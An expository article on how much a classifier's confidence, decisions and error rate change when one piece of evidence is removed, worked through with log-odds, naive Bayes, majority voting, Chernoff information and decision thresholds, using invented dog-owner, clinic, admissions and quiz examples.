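# How much accuracy an inference loses when one of its cues is removed

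## Cues, likelihood ratios and log-odds

Many judgements rest on several pieces of evidence. A doctor combines symptoms and test results, a spam filter scores the words of a message, and a demographer estimates a person's ancestry from a surname and an address. Statisticians call this classification, which means inferring the *class* a case belongs to from a set of observed *cues*. Often there are only two classes, yes and no. Removing one cue may barely change the conclusion, or it may reverse it. This matters to anyone considering skipping a medical test, leaving a field on a form blank or keeping one fact private. The effect depends on how many other cues there are and how strong they are, how close the case is to the line between yes and no, how much information the cues share, and whether the missing cue carried information that no other cue could supply.

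### From a base rate to odds

Suppose that one household in ten keeps a dog, and that 60% of households with a dog have muddy boots in the porch, compared with 20% of those without. Out of 1,000 households, 100 have a dog, and 60 of these have boots in the porch. The other 900 have no dog, and 180 of these have boots. Before a visitor looks at the porch, the ratio of households with a dog to those without is 100 to 900, or one to nine. Among households with boots, it is 60 to 180, or one to three, so seeing boots triples the ratio.

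A ratio of this kind is the *odds*, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1/9, and odds of *o* convert back to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*). The factor of three is the *likelihood ratio* of the cue: its probability if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no, here 0.6/0.2. The general rule takes two lines of Bayes' theorem:

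P(yes | cue) = P(yes) × P(cue | yes) / P(cue)

P(no | cue) = P(no) × P(cue | no) / P(cue)

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels P(cue) and leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Turing (2015) called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that has since been declassified. He derived it from the same kind of head count, using men who die of heart failure instead of dog owners.

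### Weights that add

Several cues mean several factors to multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of the odds is the *log-odds*, and the logarithm of a cue's likelihood ratio is its *weight*. With natural logarithms, which apply throughout unless another unit appears, the rule becomes:

log-odds after all cues = log-odds of the base rate + weight of cue 1 + weight of cue 2 + …

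A cue pushes towards yes if its likelihood ratio is above 1, which gives it a positive weight, and towards no if the ratio is below 1.

The sum is exact only when the cues are *independent given the class*. Turing explained the condition with his heart patients: if we already knew that a man died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor would not make it more likely that he died in bed. The same must hold among men who died of something else. The cues can still be correlated in the population as a whole, as they will be if both are more common in one class. The condition is hard to meet because the "no" class usually includes several kinds of case. For example, households without a dog include keen walkers, who are likely to have both muddy boots and a torch by the door.

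*Naive Bayes* adds up all the weights as if the cues were conditionally independent, whether or not they are. When cues overlap, the exact sum must use the weight of each new cue given those already counted. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, notes that a cue used twice adds nothing to the exact sum the second time, whereas naive Bayes would add its full weight again.

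The statistician I. J. Good did more than anyone to make this arithmetic known. He had learned it at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces the phrase "weight of evidence" to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it for the same logarithm in 1878, though Turing did not know this. Turing contributed the units. The unit is the natural ban for natural logarithms and the ban for logarithms to base 10, named after Banbury, the town where printers produced the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, and with base 2 the unit is the bit. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, explains that the motive was practical, since sums were easier to compute than products and the factor of ten simplified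 the arithmetic further.

Turing's example uses three cues for heart failure, based on medical facts he called "hopelessly inaccurate". Death in bed scores 4.3 decibans, a father who died of heart failure 3.8, and a ground-floor bedroom 10, for a total of 18.1. The base rate of one in five subtracts 6, and the remaining 12.1 decibans give odds of about 16 to 1. On the same scale, the muddy boots score 4.8 decibans, which is 1.10 natural bans or 1.6 bits. That is noticeable, since Good put the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive at about a deciban or half a deciban.

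### Five cues, then four

Suppose the visitor now finds five cues at one house: the boots, a latched garden gate, a torch by the door, a blanket in the back of the car and a worn strip of lawn. Each occurs in 60% of households with a dog and 20% of those without, and all five are independent given whether the household has a dog. The base rate contributes a log-odds of −2.20, and each cue adds 1.10. The following figures are calculated from these invented numbers.

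| Cues seen | Odds of a dog | Log-odds | Probability | Fall in probability if one more cue goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 3.30 | 0.964 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | −1.10 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 0.100 | – |

The five cues are equally strong, so each step down the table subtracts the same 1.10 from the log-odds. The probability, however, falls by about 6 percentage points at the top of the table and 25 in the middle. Describing a cue as "worth" a certain number of percentage points is therefore misleading, because the number depends mostly on the total before the cue was removed. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) prove in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* that, under naive Bayes, a cue contributes the same amount to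 the log-odds whichever other cues are present.

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good argues against measuring evidence by differences in probability. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are the same size, but the second ends in certainty, and the same rise from 0.9 would give an impossible probability of 1.15. Differences in probability can also mislead at the top of the table. The drop from 0.964 to 0.900 looks slight, but the chance that the house has no dog nearly triples, from 1 in 28 to 1 in 10.

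### Three meanings of removal

So far, removing a cue has meant dropping its weight from the sum, but there are other ways to remove one, and they give different results. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 methods that explain a model's output by removing its inputs. Some replace the input with a neutral value, some average over the values it might have had, and some train a separate model without it. For a sum of weights, there are three cases to distinguish.

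In the simplest case, the cue is unobserved. The visitor cannot see into the porch, so the term for the boots drops out and the probability is 0.900. Ridgeway (2025) handles missing entries this way in *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier*, lecture notes on predicting which parolees in the US state of Georgia will be arrested again within three years. The method assumes that a missing entry carries no information. Where it might, as when people leave a field blank because the answer would count against them, Ridgeway gives "missing" its own weight. In the Georgia data, a blank offence field has a weight of only −0.04.

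If the visitor instead looks into the porch and finds no boots, their absence is an observation with its own likelihood ratio, 0.4/0.8, and its own weight, −0.69. The log-odds lose the 1.10 that the boots would have added and a further 0.69, and the probability falls to 0.818. Cues with the same likelihood ratio when present can have different weights when absent. An item that 3% of dog owners and 1% of other households own also has a ratio of 3, but its absence has a weight of only −0.02, because few households in either group own one. Among Ridgeway's parolees, an earlier conviction for violence has a weight of +0.14 and the lack of one −0.07.

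Deleting the term for an unobserved cue gives exactly the same probability as averaging over the values the cue could take, given the remaining cues. In the dog example, the other four cues give a 0.56 chance that the hidden porch contains boots (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2). The inferred probability is 0.964 with boots and 0.818 without, so the average is 0.56 × 0.964 + 0.44 × 0.818 = 0.900, the same figure as deleting the term. Covert and colleagues argue that this kind of averaging is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. Lemaire and colleagues average the cue's weight over the whole population instead of the probability, which would put the household at 0.87.

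Finally, someone may refit the model by deleting the column for boots from the past records and estimating all the weights again. Under naive Bayes this has no further effect, because each weight comes from its own table of counts and the other four stay the same. If a model estimates its weights jointly and the cues are correlated, the remaining weights can change to capture some of the information that boots provided. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, compare filling in the missing value with switching to a reduced model built without the cue.

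From here on, "removal" without further qualification means that the cue is unobserved and its term drops out of the sum.

### Three meanings of loss

People often act on a yes or no rather than on the exact probability, so they need a *threshold*. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use the example of three pregnancy tests whose combined result counts as a confirmation when the probability reaches 0.9, or 2.197 in log-odds. Good, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, credits Turing with the idea of accepting a hypothesis once the running total of weights reaches one threshold and rejecting it if the total falls below another.

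The *margin* is the distance between the log-odds and the threshold, and it determines whether a loss of confidence changes the answer. With a probability threshold of 0.5 (log-odds of 0), the house with five cues has a margin of 3.30, and the answer is still yes without the boots. With a threshold of 0.95 (log-odds of 2.94), the margin is only 0.35, and removing the boots changes the answer to no.

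A changed decision is not necessarily a worse one, and this is why the error rate over a whole population needs separate treatment. Suppose that the visitor checks all five cues at each of 100,000 households, notes every one as present or absent, and answers yes above a probability of 0.5. That works out as a rule of at least four cues out of five. It misses 6,630 of the 10,000 households with a dog and wrongly picks out 605 of the other 90,000, an error rate of 7.2%. If the porches are hidden, the best rule becomes three cues out of four, with 5,248 misses and 2,448 false alarms, or 7.7%. The removal changes the answer for 3,225 households, but 1,382 of those answers were wrong before and are now right, against 1,843 that go the other way. The net cost is 461 errors, less than half a percentage point. (Answering "no dog" everywhere, with no cues at all, would be wrong for 10%.)

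In Ridgeway's data, too, removing a cue can change one person's probability a lot but probably adds few errors across the population. One parolee, a woman of about 40 with some college education, has a log-odds total of −0.57, which gives her a 36% probability of a new arrest. Her sex contributes −0.49 to that total, and without this cue her probability would be 48%. Across the parolees whom Ridgeway held back for testing, his six cues together give an error rate of 36.9%, while predicting a new arrest for everybody would be wrong about 42% of the time. All six cues together prevent only about five errors per hundred predictions, so removing any one of them would probably not add many more than that.

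From here on, "accuracy" refers to the error rate over a population. We describe a fall in confidence or a changed decision in a single case in those terms, not as a loss of accuracy.

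## Many equal and independent cues

The effect of removing a cue on the error rate is easiest to calculate when all the cues are alike. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a certain infection and that a doctor can run *n* different tests for it. Each test comes out positive or negative and is right with probability *p*, whether or not the patient is infected. The tests are independent given the patient's infection status. All figures for this invented clinic are calculated, with *p* = 0.7 unless stated otherwise.

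### Majority vote

A positive test has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*) and a negative test has the inverse, so their weights are the same size with opposite signs: +0.85 and −0.85 for *p* = 0.7. The even prior odds contribute a log-odds of 0. With *a* positive and *b* negative tests, the total is

log-odds = (*a* − *b*) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

This is above zero exactly when *a* is larger than *b*, so a doctor makes the fewest errors by going with the majority of the tests. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give this proof as the starting point for a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under the theorem, a majority of independent jurors, each right more than half the time, is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

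Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, offer another way to see why no other rule can do better. Three positive and two negative results can come from an infected patient, with three tests right and two wrong, or from a healthy one, with two right and three wrong. The doctor sees the same results in both cases and has to give the same answer, so one of the two patients will get the wrong one. The majority vote sides with the more probable case, here by 7 to 3, and it does so for every possible set of results. (If some tests are more reliable than others, the best rule gives them larger weights.)

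The tests must also be equally reliable for infected and healthy patients. Suppose each test is positive for 40% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones, so that it is right 65% of the time on average. As the number of tests grows, the share of positives settles near 40% for infected patients and 10% for healthy ones. Both shares are below half, so a doctor who follows the majority ends up calling everybody healthy and is right only half of the time. Calling a patient infected when at least a quarter of the tests are positive would bring the accuracy close to 100%. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* describes this failure in groups that decide by majority. The dog owner's cues were also more reliable for one group than the other, since each was present in 60% of households with a dog and absent from 80% of the others. At even prior odds,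 the best rule is to answer yes when more than 39% of those cues are present.

### Even numbers of tests

Only an even number of yes-or-no tests can tie, in which case the doctor tosses a coin. We can therefore count half of the ties as errors, as *A Large Deviations Result for Aggregation of Independent Noisy Observations* (2011) does for networks of noisy sensors. Two tests are both right with probability 0.49 and disagree with probability 0.42, so their accuracy is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, the same as that of one test alone.

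In general, 2*m* tests are exactly as accurate as 2*m* − 1. Suppose one doctor uses all 2*m* results and another ignores the last. If the 2*m* results are not tied, one side leads by at least two, so the same side still leads without the last test and both doctors give the same answer. If they are tied, the weights cancel and the probability of infection is exactly one half, so an answer is right half of the time whether it comes from a coin flip or from the majority of the first 2*m* − 1 tests. The two doctors therefore have the same error rate.

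*Multiple-shot labeling of quantum observables* (2024) derives the same result algebraically for repeated uses of a quantum measurement, using Pascal's identity to split each binomial coefficient into two. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011) finds it in groups of people who vote and break ties with a coin flip, where adding one member may bring no improvement.

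Removing one test from an even number therefore does not reduce accuracy. If the doctor drops one of ten tests, about 5% of patients get a different answer, but exactly as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

The balance depends on the even prior odds. If 60% of the patients are infected, the doctor can break a tie by answering yes, which is right 60% of the time. Accuracy is then 70.0% with one test, 74.2% with two and 78.4% with three, so removing one test lowers accuracy by 4.2 percentage points whether the doctor starts with two or three.

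At even odds the second test adds nothing, but the doctor needs it to benefit from a third. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012) found the same kind of dependence in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, a study of how to choose clinical signs for diagnosing scrapie, a disease of sheep. They prove that an extra cue never raises the error of the best rule when the probabilities are known. A cue that cannot change any decision leaves the error unchanged, but it can still make later cues useful. A later cue can also reduce the error more than an earlier one. In one of their examples, the first sign reduces the error from 0.300 to 0.220, a drop of 0.080, and the second reduces it to 0.123, a drop of 0.097.

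### Odd numbers of tests

Removing one test from an odd number, 2*k* + 1, leaves an even number that can tie. The missing test matters only in those ties. It would have been right with probability *p*, while the coin that replaces it is right half of the time. The loss of accuracy is therefore the probability of a tie multiplied by *p* − ½:

loss = C(2*k*, *k*) × (*p*(1 − *p*))^*k* × (*p* − ½)

Here C(2*k*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 2*k* tests are right. Since C(2*k*, *k*) is twice C(2*k* − 1, *k*), the same loss can be written as

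loss = C(2*k* − 1, *k*) × (*p*(1 − *p*))^*k* × (2*p* − 1)

Because 2*k* tests are as accurate as 2*k* − 1, this is also the gain from adding two tests to 2*k* − 1. Shteingart and colleagues derive it in that form, as does *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021). Both derivations use the fact that two new tests can overturn only a majority of one, and only if both go against it. Going from 9 tests to 11 corrects a wrong answer for 3.6% of patients and gives a wrong answer to 1.5% who had a right one, a net gain of 2.1 percentage points.

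| Tests before removal | Accuracy before removal | Loss if one test goes (percentage points) | Errors per million patients, before and after | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 8.4 | 216,000 → 300,000 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.3 | 163,080 → 216,000 | 1.32 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 2.1 | 78,225 → 98,809 | 1.26 |
| 21 | 97.4% | 0.6 | 26,390 → 32,553 | 1.23 |
| 51 | 99.86% | 0.03 | 1,364 → 1,651 | 1.21 |
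| 101 | 99.999% | 0.0003 | 13 → 16 | 1.20 |

The loss shrinks as the number of tests grows because the remaining tests tie less often. When one of three tests is removed, the other two tie for 42% of patients. Ten remaining tests tie for 10% of patients, and twenty tie for 3%. Each test is as reliable as before, but it decides the answer for fewer patients. The table assumes the tests are fully independent. If they were correlated, accuracy would level off well below 99.999%.

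### Graded cues

Many cues are numbers, such as a temperature or the concentration of a protein in the blood. Suppose a cue's scores follow a normal distribution among both infected and uninfected patients, with the same spread but a higher average among the infected. The *separation*, *d'*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If *x* is a patient's score, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the averages, its weight is *d'* × *x*. A score at the midpoint has no weight, and a score far above or below it counts strongly for or against infection.

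The weights of independent scores add up to a total that is also normally distributed. Its average is *D*²/2 for infected patients and −*D*²/2 for healthy ones, its standard deviation is *D* in both groups, and

*D*² = *d'*₁² + *d'*₂² + …

The squared separations therefore add, and the totals of the two groups lie *D* standard deviations apart. At even prior odds the threshold is halfway between them, so the accuracy is Φ(*D*/2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. *A Distance-Based Branch and Bound Feature Selection Algorithm* (Frank, Geiger and Yakhini, 2012) uses a related measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, to choose the best set of cues. This distance also adds across independent cues, and with equal spreads it is one eighth of the squared separation.

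If each cue has a separation of 1, *n* cues have a total separation of √*n*. Removing one of five cues reduces accuracy from 0.868 to 0.841, while removing one of 20 reduces it only from 0.987 to 0.985. Exact ties have zero probability, so removing a cue always lowers accuracy, whether the number of cues is odd or even.

A single graded cue of this kind is right 69.1% of the time, slightly less often than a test with *p* = 0.7. But five graded cues together are right 86.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for five tests, because a graded score also shows how clear the evidence is. If the doctor reduced each score to positive or negative and counted the results, accuracy would fall to 82.5%. According to *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds*, the sensitivity of a voting group grows as roughly 0.80 × √*n*. Sensitivity grows as √*n* when graded scores are added up,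 so a vote among 100 weak cues is about as accurate as the sum of 64 graded ones.

### Chernoff information

For both kinds of cue, the error eventually falls by a roughly constant percentage with each cue added. *Chernoff information*, which Herman Chernoff introduced in 1952, measures how fast it falls. *Chernoff information of exponential families* (Nielsen, 2011) gives the derivation. Each possible set of results has a probability of occurring together with an infection and a probability of occurring without one. The best rule picks the answer with the larger probability, so its error is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all possible sets of results.

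The smaller of two numbers *a* and *b* is never larger than *a*^α × *b*^(1 − α), for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting this expression gives an upper bound on the error, and for independent cues the bound splits into one factor per cue. With *n* identical cues and even prior odds,

error ≤ ½ × *c*^*n*

where *c* is the sum of P(*x* | yes)^α × P(*x* | no)^(1 − α) over all values *x* of one cue, with α chosen to make the sum as small as possible. The Chernoff information of the cue is −ln *c*. For a yes-or-no test, *c* is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.917 for *p* = 0.7 and gives a Chernoff information of 0.087. For a graded cue it is *d'*²/8, a formula that Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, use to compare how easily a classifier can separate the classes in different groups of people. A separation of 1 gives 0.125.

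The bound overestimates the error, giving 8.0% for 21 tests when the true figure is 2.6%, but its rate of decline is much more accurate. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) proves that the error approaches a constant multiple of *c*^*n*/√*n*, and that the benefit of one more cue shrinks at the same rate. The proof excludes cues whose weights fall on an evenly spaced grid, such as equal yes-or-no tests. For these tests, the formula for the loss gives the same rate over pairs, because each loss in the series 3, 5, 7, … is 4*p*(1 − *p*) × (2*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 2) times the one before, and this ratio approaches *c*².

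The accuracy of a single cue can be a bad guide to this rate. Frank and colleagues compare two types of graded cue whose spreads differ between the classes. A single type A cue has an error of 19.5% and a single type B cue 20.8%, but five type A cues have an error of 2.53% and five type B cues 2.29%. The Chernoff information, calculated from their parameters, is about 0.385 for A and 0.418 for B. Moscarini and Smith prove that, with enough cues, the type with more Chernoff information is better whatever the prior odds and however serious each kind of error is, though the number of cues needed depends on both.

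### Absolute and relative loss

If adding a cue multiplies the error by about *c*, removing one multiplies it by about 1/*c*. For graded cues with a separation of 1, this factor approaches 1.13 as the number of cues grows. The √*n* in the formula makes it larger when there are fewer cues, so removing one of five multiplies the error by 1.20 and removing one of 20 multiplies it by 1.16. For tests with *p* = 0.7, the long-run factor is 1.09 per test, averaged over odd and even numbers of tests. Removing a test from an even number leaves the error unchanged, while removing one from a large odd number multiplies it by about 1.19.

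The absolute loss therefore approaches zero as the number of cues grows, while the relative loss levels off. Which removal is worse can even depend on which of the two is measured. When *p* = 0.7, losing one of 21 tests lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and raises the number of errors by 23%. When *p* = 0.8, it lowers accuracy by only 0.06 points but raises the number of errors by 63%. With three tests, the absolute loss is also larger for the more reliable kind, at 9.6 points against 8.4. Moscarini and Smith's theorem implies that when there are many cues, the last one adds less accuracy the more reliable the cues are.

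For one decision about one person, the absolute loss is usually what matters. A patient who refuses one of 21 tests in the hope of hiding an infection raises the chance of a wrong answer only from 2.6% to 3.3%, so refusing gives hardly any protection. The absolute loss also determines whether a cue is worth paying for. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* calculates the total cost of a panel by adding the price of its judges to the cost of a wrong decision multiplied by its probability. Another judge is worth adding as long as the expected saving from fewer errors exceeds the judge's price. By the same reasoning, a fifth graded cue with a separation of 1 is worth buying if an error costs more than 37 times as much as the cue, while a twentieth is worth buying only if an error costs more than about 500 times as much.

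The relative loss matters more when errors are already rare and somebody has to keep their number within a limit or deal with each one. A laboratory that runs 101 such tests on each of ten million samples would make about 129 errors. Without one of the tests it would make 155, and the staff who investigate errors would have a fifth more work, although accuracy would fall by only 0.0003 percentage points. Repeated removals compound, so without ten of the tests there would be 324 errors, two and a half times as many as with all 101.

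A ratio can also be more informative than a difference when comparing groups. Error rates of 2% and 1% differ by the same amount as 41% and 40%, but in the first case members of one group are twice as likely to be misjudged. Nichani and colleagues compare groups by the difference in their Chernoff information, which corresponds to a ratio of error rates, whereas common measures of fairness subtract one rate from the other.

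## Cues of unequal strength and the decision threshold

The clinic's tests were all equally reliable, so it made no difference which one the doctor left out. Real cues usually differ in strength. Suppose a patient shows eleven signs of an infection. The signs are independent given whether the patient has the infection. One sign has a likelihood ratio of 20, and each of the other ten has a ratio of 1.5. Together, the ten weak signs multiply the odds by 57.7, almost three times as much as the strong sign. The table gives the probability of infection, calculated from these invented numbers.

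| Share of patients infected | All eleven signs | Without the strong sign | Without one weak sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.921 | 0.368 | 0.886 |

Suppose a doctor answers yes when the probability of infection is above 0.5. If the doctor starts from even odds, the answer without the strong sign is still yes, with 98% confidence. If only 1% of patients have the infection, removing the strong sign changes the answer to no, while removing a weak sign leaves it at yes.

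### When a removal changes the decision

At the 1% base rate, the log-odds come to about 2.5. The base rate contributes −4.6, the strong sign 3.0 and the weak signs 4.1 between them. A probability threshold of 0.5 is a log-odds of 0, so the margin is also 2.5. Removing a cue subtracts its weight from the margin:

margin after removal = margin before removal − weight of the cue

The decision changes only if this subtraction takes the margin across zero, so the removed cue must favor the current answer and its weight must be larger in magnitude than the margin. Removing a cue that favors the other answer makes the current one more secure. When the margin is 2.5, losing the strong sign, with its weight of 3.0, changes the answer. Losing one weak sign, with a weight of 0.4, does not, and the doctor would have to lose seven of the ten weak signs before the answer changed. At even prior odds the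 margin is 7.1, and no single sign is large enough to change the answer.

When the margin is small, removing a weak cue can change the decision just as removing a strong one can. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes an invented naive Bayes classifier for university admissions. It assumes that 30% of applicants belong in the class "admit" and uses a threshold of 0.5. Its four cues are whether applicants have work experience, are applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and have good enough grades. An applicant with everything except the grades gets a probability of 0.564, a margin of only 0.26 in log-odds. The three favourable cues all have weights larger than this margin (2.26 for work experience, 1.25 for the first application and 0.98 for the exam), so hiding any one of them changes the answer to no. The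 probability falls to 0.33 without the exam and to 0.12 without the work experience. Hiding the poor grades, which have a weight of −3.39, would raise it to 0.97.

As with the muddy boots, hiding a favourable cue lowers the probability less than learning that it is absent. Another applicant has work experience and good grades but has applied before and failed the exam, which gives a probability of 0.906. The probability falls to 0.5001 if the work experience is unknown, so the applicant just gets in, and to 0.043 if the applicant is known to have none. Shih and colleagues look for the smallest set of favourable cues that would keep the decision at yes even if all the others turned unfavourable, which is a stricter requirement than keeping it at yes when the others are removed. For an applicant with all four cues in favour, that set is work experience and good grades.

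Checking the cases closest to the threshold is enough to show whether removing a cue would change the answer for anybody. Chan and Darwiche prove a general version of this for any change to a cue's weights, and removal is the special case in which all the weights become zero. In their pregnancy example, where a yes requires a probability of 0.9, a positive urine test has a weight of 1.92. The set of results closest to the threshold that includes a positive urine test and leads to a yes has a margin of 1.13. The test's weight is larger than this margin, so removing the test changes that yes to a no. A negative urine test has a weight of −1.20, and the closest no that includes one has a margin of −1.99, so removing a negative result never changes the answer.

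### What a changed decision costs

We can tell from the margin which decisions change, but not how many errors the changes add. Let *p* be the probability of yes given all the cues, and suppose that the threshold is 0.5. The classifier then gives the more probable answer, which is right with probability *p* if it is yes and 1 − *p* if it is no. The accuracy is the average of this probability over all cases. G. F. Hughes used this formula in a 1968 paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

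If removing a cue changes the answer in a case, the new answer is right with the smaller of the two probabilities. The difference between them is |2*p* − 1|. Cases whose answer stays the same lose nothing, so

loss of accuracy = share of cases whose answer changes × average of |2*p* − 1| among them

Here *p* is the probability before the removal, and the formula is exact if the classifier's probabilities are correct. It explains why hiding the porches in the dog example changed the answer for 3,225 households but added only 461 errors. All of these households had three of the other four cues and no boots. Their probability of having a dog was 3/7, so each changed answer added |2*p* − 1| = 1/7 of an error on average, or about 461 errors in total.

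Changed decisions near the threshold reduce accuracy only slightly, because the original answers were almost as likely to be wrong as the new ones. If the probability *p* that "yes" is correct is 0.51, "yes" is wrong in 49 cases out of 100 and "no" in 51, so changing 100 answers from "yes" to "no" adds two errors on average. If *p* is 0.95, it adds 90.

Removing a weak cue can change only decisions near the threshold, which further limits the loss of accuracy. A decision changes only if its margin is smaller than the cue's weight, so the odds in favour of the original answer cannot exceed the cue's likelihood ratio *r* (or 1/*r*, for a cue that points to no). The accuracy lost per changed decision is therefore at most (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). This limit is 0.20 for a ratio of 1.5, 0.50 for a ratio of 3 and 0.90 for a ratio of 20.

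We apply the formula to the admissions classifier, using the error rates Shih and colleagues give for each cue. With all four cues, the classifier gets 2.7% of applicants wrong.

| Cue removed | Answers that change | Average of \|2*p* − 1\| | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 8.0% | 0.74 | 5.9 |
| Grades | 7.2% | 0.77 | 5.5 |
| First application | 1.0% | 0.18 | 0.2 |
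| Entrance exam | 1.0% | 0.18 | 0.2 |

Removing work experience changes eight times as many answers as removing the exam, but it reduces accuracy by 34 times as much. Most of the applicants whose answers change have good grades and nothing else in their favour. With all four cues, the classifier gives them a 4% chance of belonging in the "admit" class and correctly rejects nearly all of them. When the work experience cue is removed, it gives them a 50.01% chance and admits them.

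The exam and the first application have different weights, but removing either has exactly the same effect. The remaining three cues always produce the same decisions as a rule that admits everyone with both work experience and good grades. Once one of the two weaker cues is removed, the other no longer affects any decision, so removing both loses no more accuracy than removing one. The losses from single removals therefore can't be added together to find the loss from removing several cues.

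### A quiz with a lenient pass mark

A threshold of 0.5 gives all errors equal weight. When some errors are more serious than others, accuracy can be a poor measure of the effect of removing a cue. Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the example of an instructor who uses three questions to identify students who have mastered a difficult subject. Only 10% of the students have mastered it. The first question is a strong indicator, the second is easy, and the third is so hard that only 40% of the knowledgeable students get it right. The instructor does not want to fail anyone who may have grasped the subject, so students pass if their probability of mastery is at least 0.07.

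Students pass if they answer the first question and at least one of the others correctly, and 32% of them do. Only 10% of all students have mastered the subject, so at least 22% pass without having mastered it. Failing everyone would be wrong for only 10%. If removing a question led to everyone failing, accuracy would therefore increase, but the quiz would no longer serve its purpose.

Choi and Van den Broeck instead measure how often the shortened quiz leads to the same decision as the full one. Their *expected classification agreement* is the total probability of all sets of answers for which the two decisions match, whether or not those decisions are right. They want to preserve a classifier's behaviour because experts may have built their knowledge into it, and because two classifiers with similar accuracy can make very different kinds of errors. For example, one may be more biased against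 women than the other.

The agreement depends on which questions remain and on the new threshold. The following rates of correct answers are consistent with the pass rate and most of the other figures in the example: 95% of knowledgeable students and 35% of the rest for question 1, 95% and 65% for question 2, and 40% and 20% for question 3. The table shows the agreement calculated from these rates, first with the original threshold and then with the new thresholds that Choi and Van den Broeck consider.

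| Questions kept | Agreement with threshold 0.07 | Agreement with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 91% | 91% (threshold 0.10) |
| 2 and 3 | 59% | 68% (threshold 0.30) |
| 3 only | 32% | 66% (threshold 0.15) |

Dropping the easy question changes the result only for the 9% of students who get the first question right and both others wrong. These students now pass. Dropping the first question changes far more results. The remaining two questions can never raise the probability above 0.25, so everybody fails at a threshold of 0.30. This matches the original decision only for the 68% who would have failed anyway.

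Choi and Van den Broeck give the last figure in the table as 75%, but the rest of their example implies about 66%. That is the sum of the about 10% of students who pass the full quiz and get question 3 right and the about 56% who fail the full quiz and get question 3 wrong.

### Resetting the threshold

With question 3 alone and the original threshold of 0.07, everybody passes, because a wrong answer to a hard question lowers the probability only from the base rate of 0.10 to 0.08. The full quiz could fail students because several wrong answers together lowered their probability below the threshold. To fail anybody on question 3, the instructor has to raise the threshold above 0.08. Any threshold between 0.08 and 0.18 passes the students who got the question right and fails those who got it wrong.

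More generally, a shortened quiz preserves the most decisions when it gives each combination of remaining answers the decision the full quiz would most often have made. Choi and Van den Broeck prove that a single new threshold can produce all of these decisions if the removed cues are independent of the remaining ones given the class. If they are correlated given the class, there may be no such threshold.

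They also compared their method with an earlier one that chooses the cues to keep but does not adjust the threshold. They used seven data sets, kept at most a third of the cues and tried original thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Adjusting the threshold as well gave higher agreement in 16% of the runs.

However, the threshold should stay where it is if it reflects how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. A threshold of 0.07 suits an instructor who considers failing a student who has mastered the subject about 13 times as bad as passing one who has not (0.93/0.07). With the same answer rates as before and 1,000 students, the full quiz fails 8 students who have mastered the subject and passes 227 who have not. If each wrong pass counts as 1 and each wrong fail as about 13, the weighted total of errors is 331. Without question 1 and with the old threshold, the quiz fails 5 students who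 have mastered the subject and passes 585 who have not, for a total of 651. Raising the threshold to 0.30 fails all 100 students who have mastered the subject, for a total of 1,329. The new threshold increases the agreement from 59% to 68% but doubles the weighted total of errors.

A threshold expressed as a count or a sum of points may need to change when a cue is removed, because each score then means something different. In the dog example, the best rule changed from four cues out of five to three out of four, even though the probability threshold remained at 0.5.

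### Deciding before all the cues are in

The agreement is an average over everyone who takes the quiz. For one person, the corresponding measure is the *same-decision probability*, the probability that the current decision would stay the same if the missing cues became known. In *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, Derks and de Waal (2021) present it as a way for doctors to judge whether they have enough information to decide and, if not, what to find out next.

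Suppose a student has answered only the first question. If the answer is wrong, the student fails whatever happens on the other two, so the same-decision probability is 100%. If it is right, the student is on course to pass and fails only if both remaining answers are wrong. The probability of that is 22%, so the same-decision probability is 78%. Since 41% of students get the first question right, the average same-decision probability is 0.41 × 0.78 + 0.59 × 1 = 0.91.

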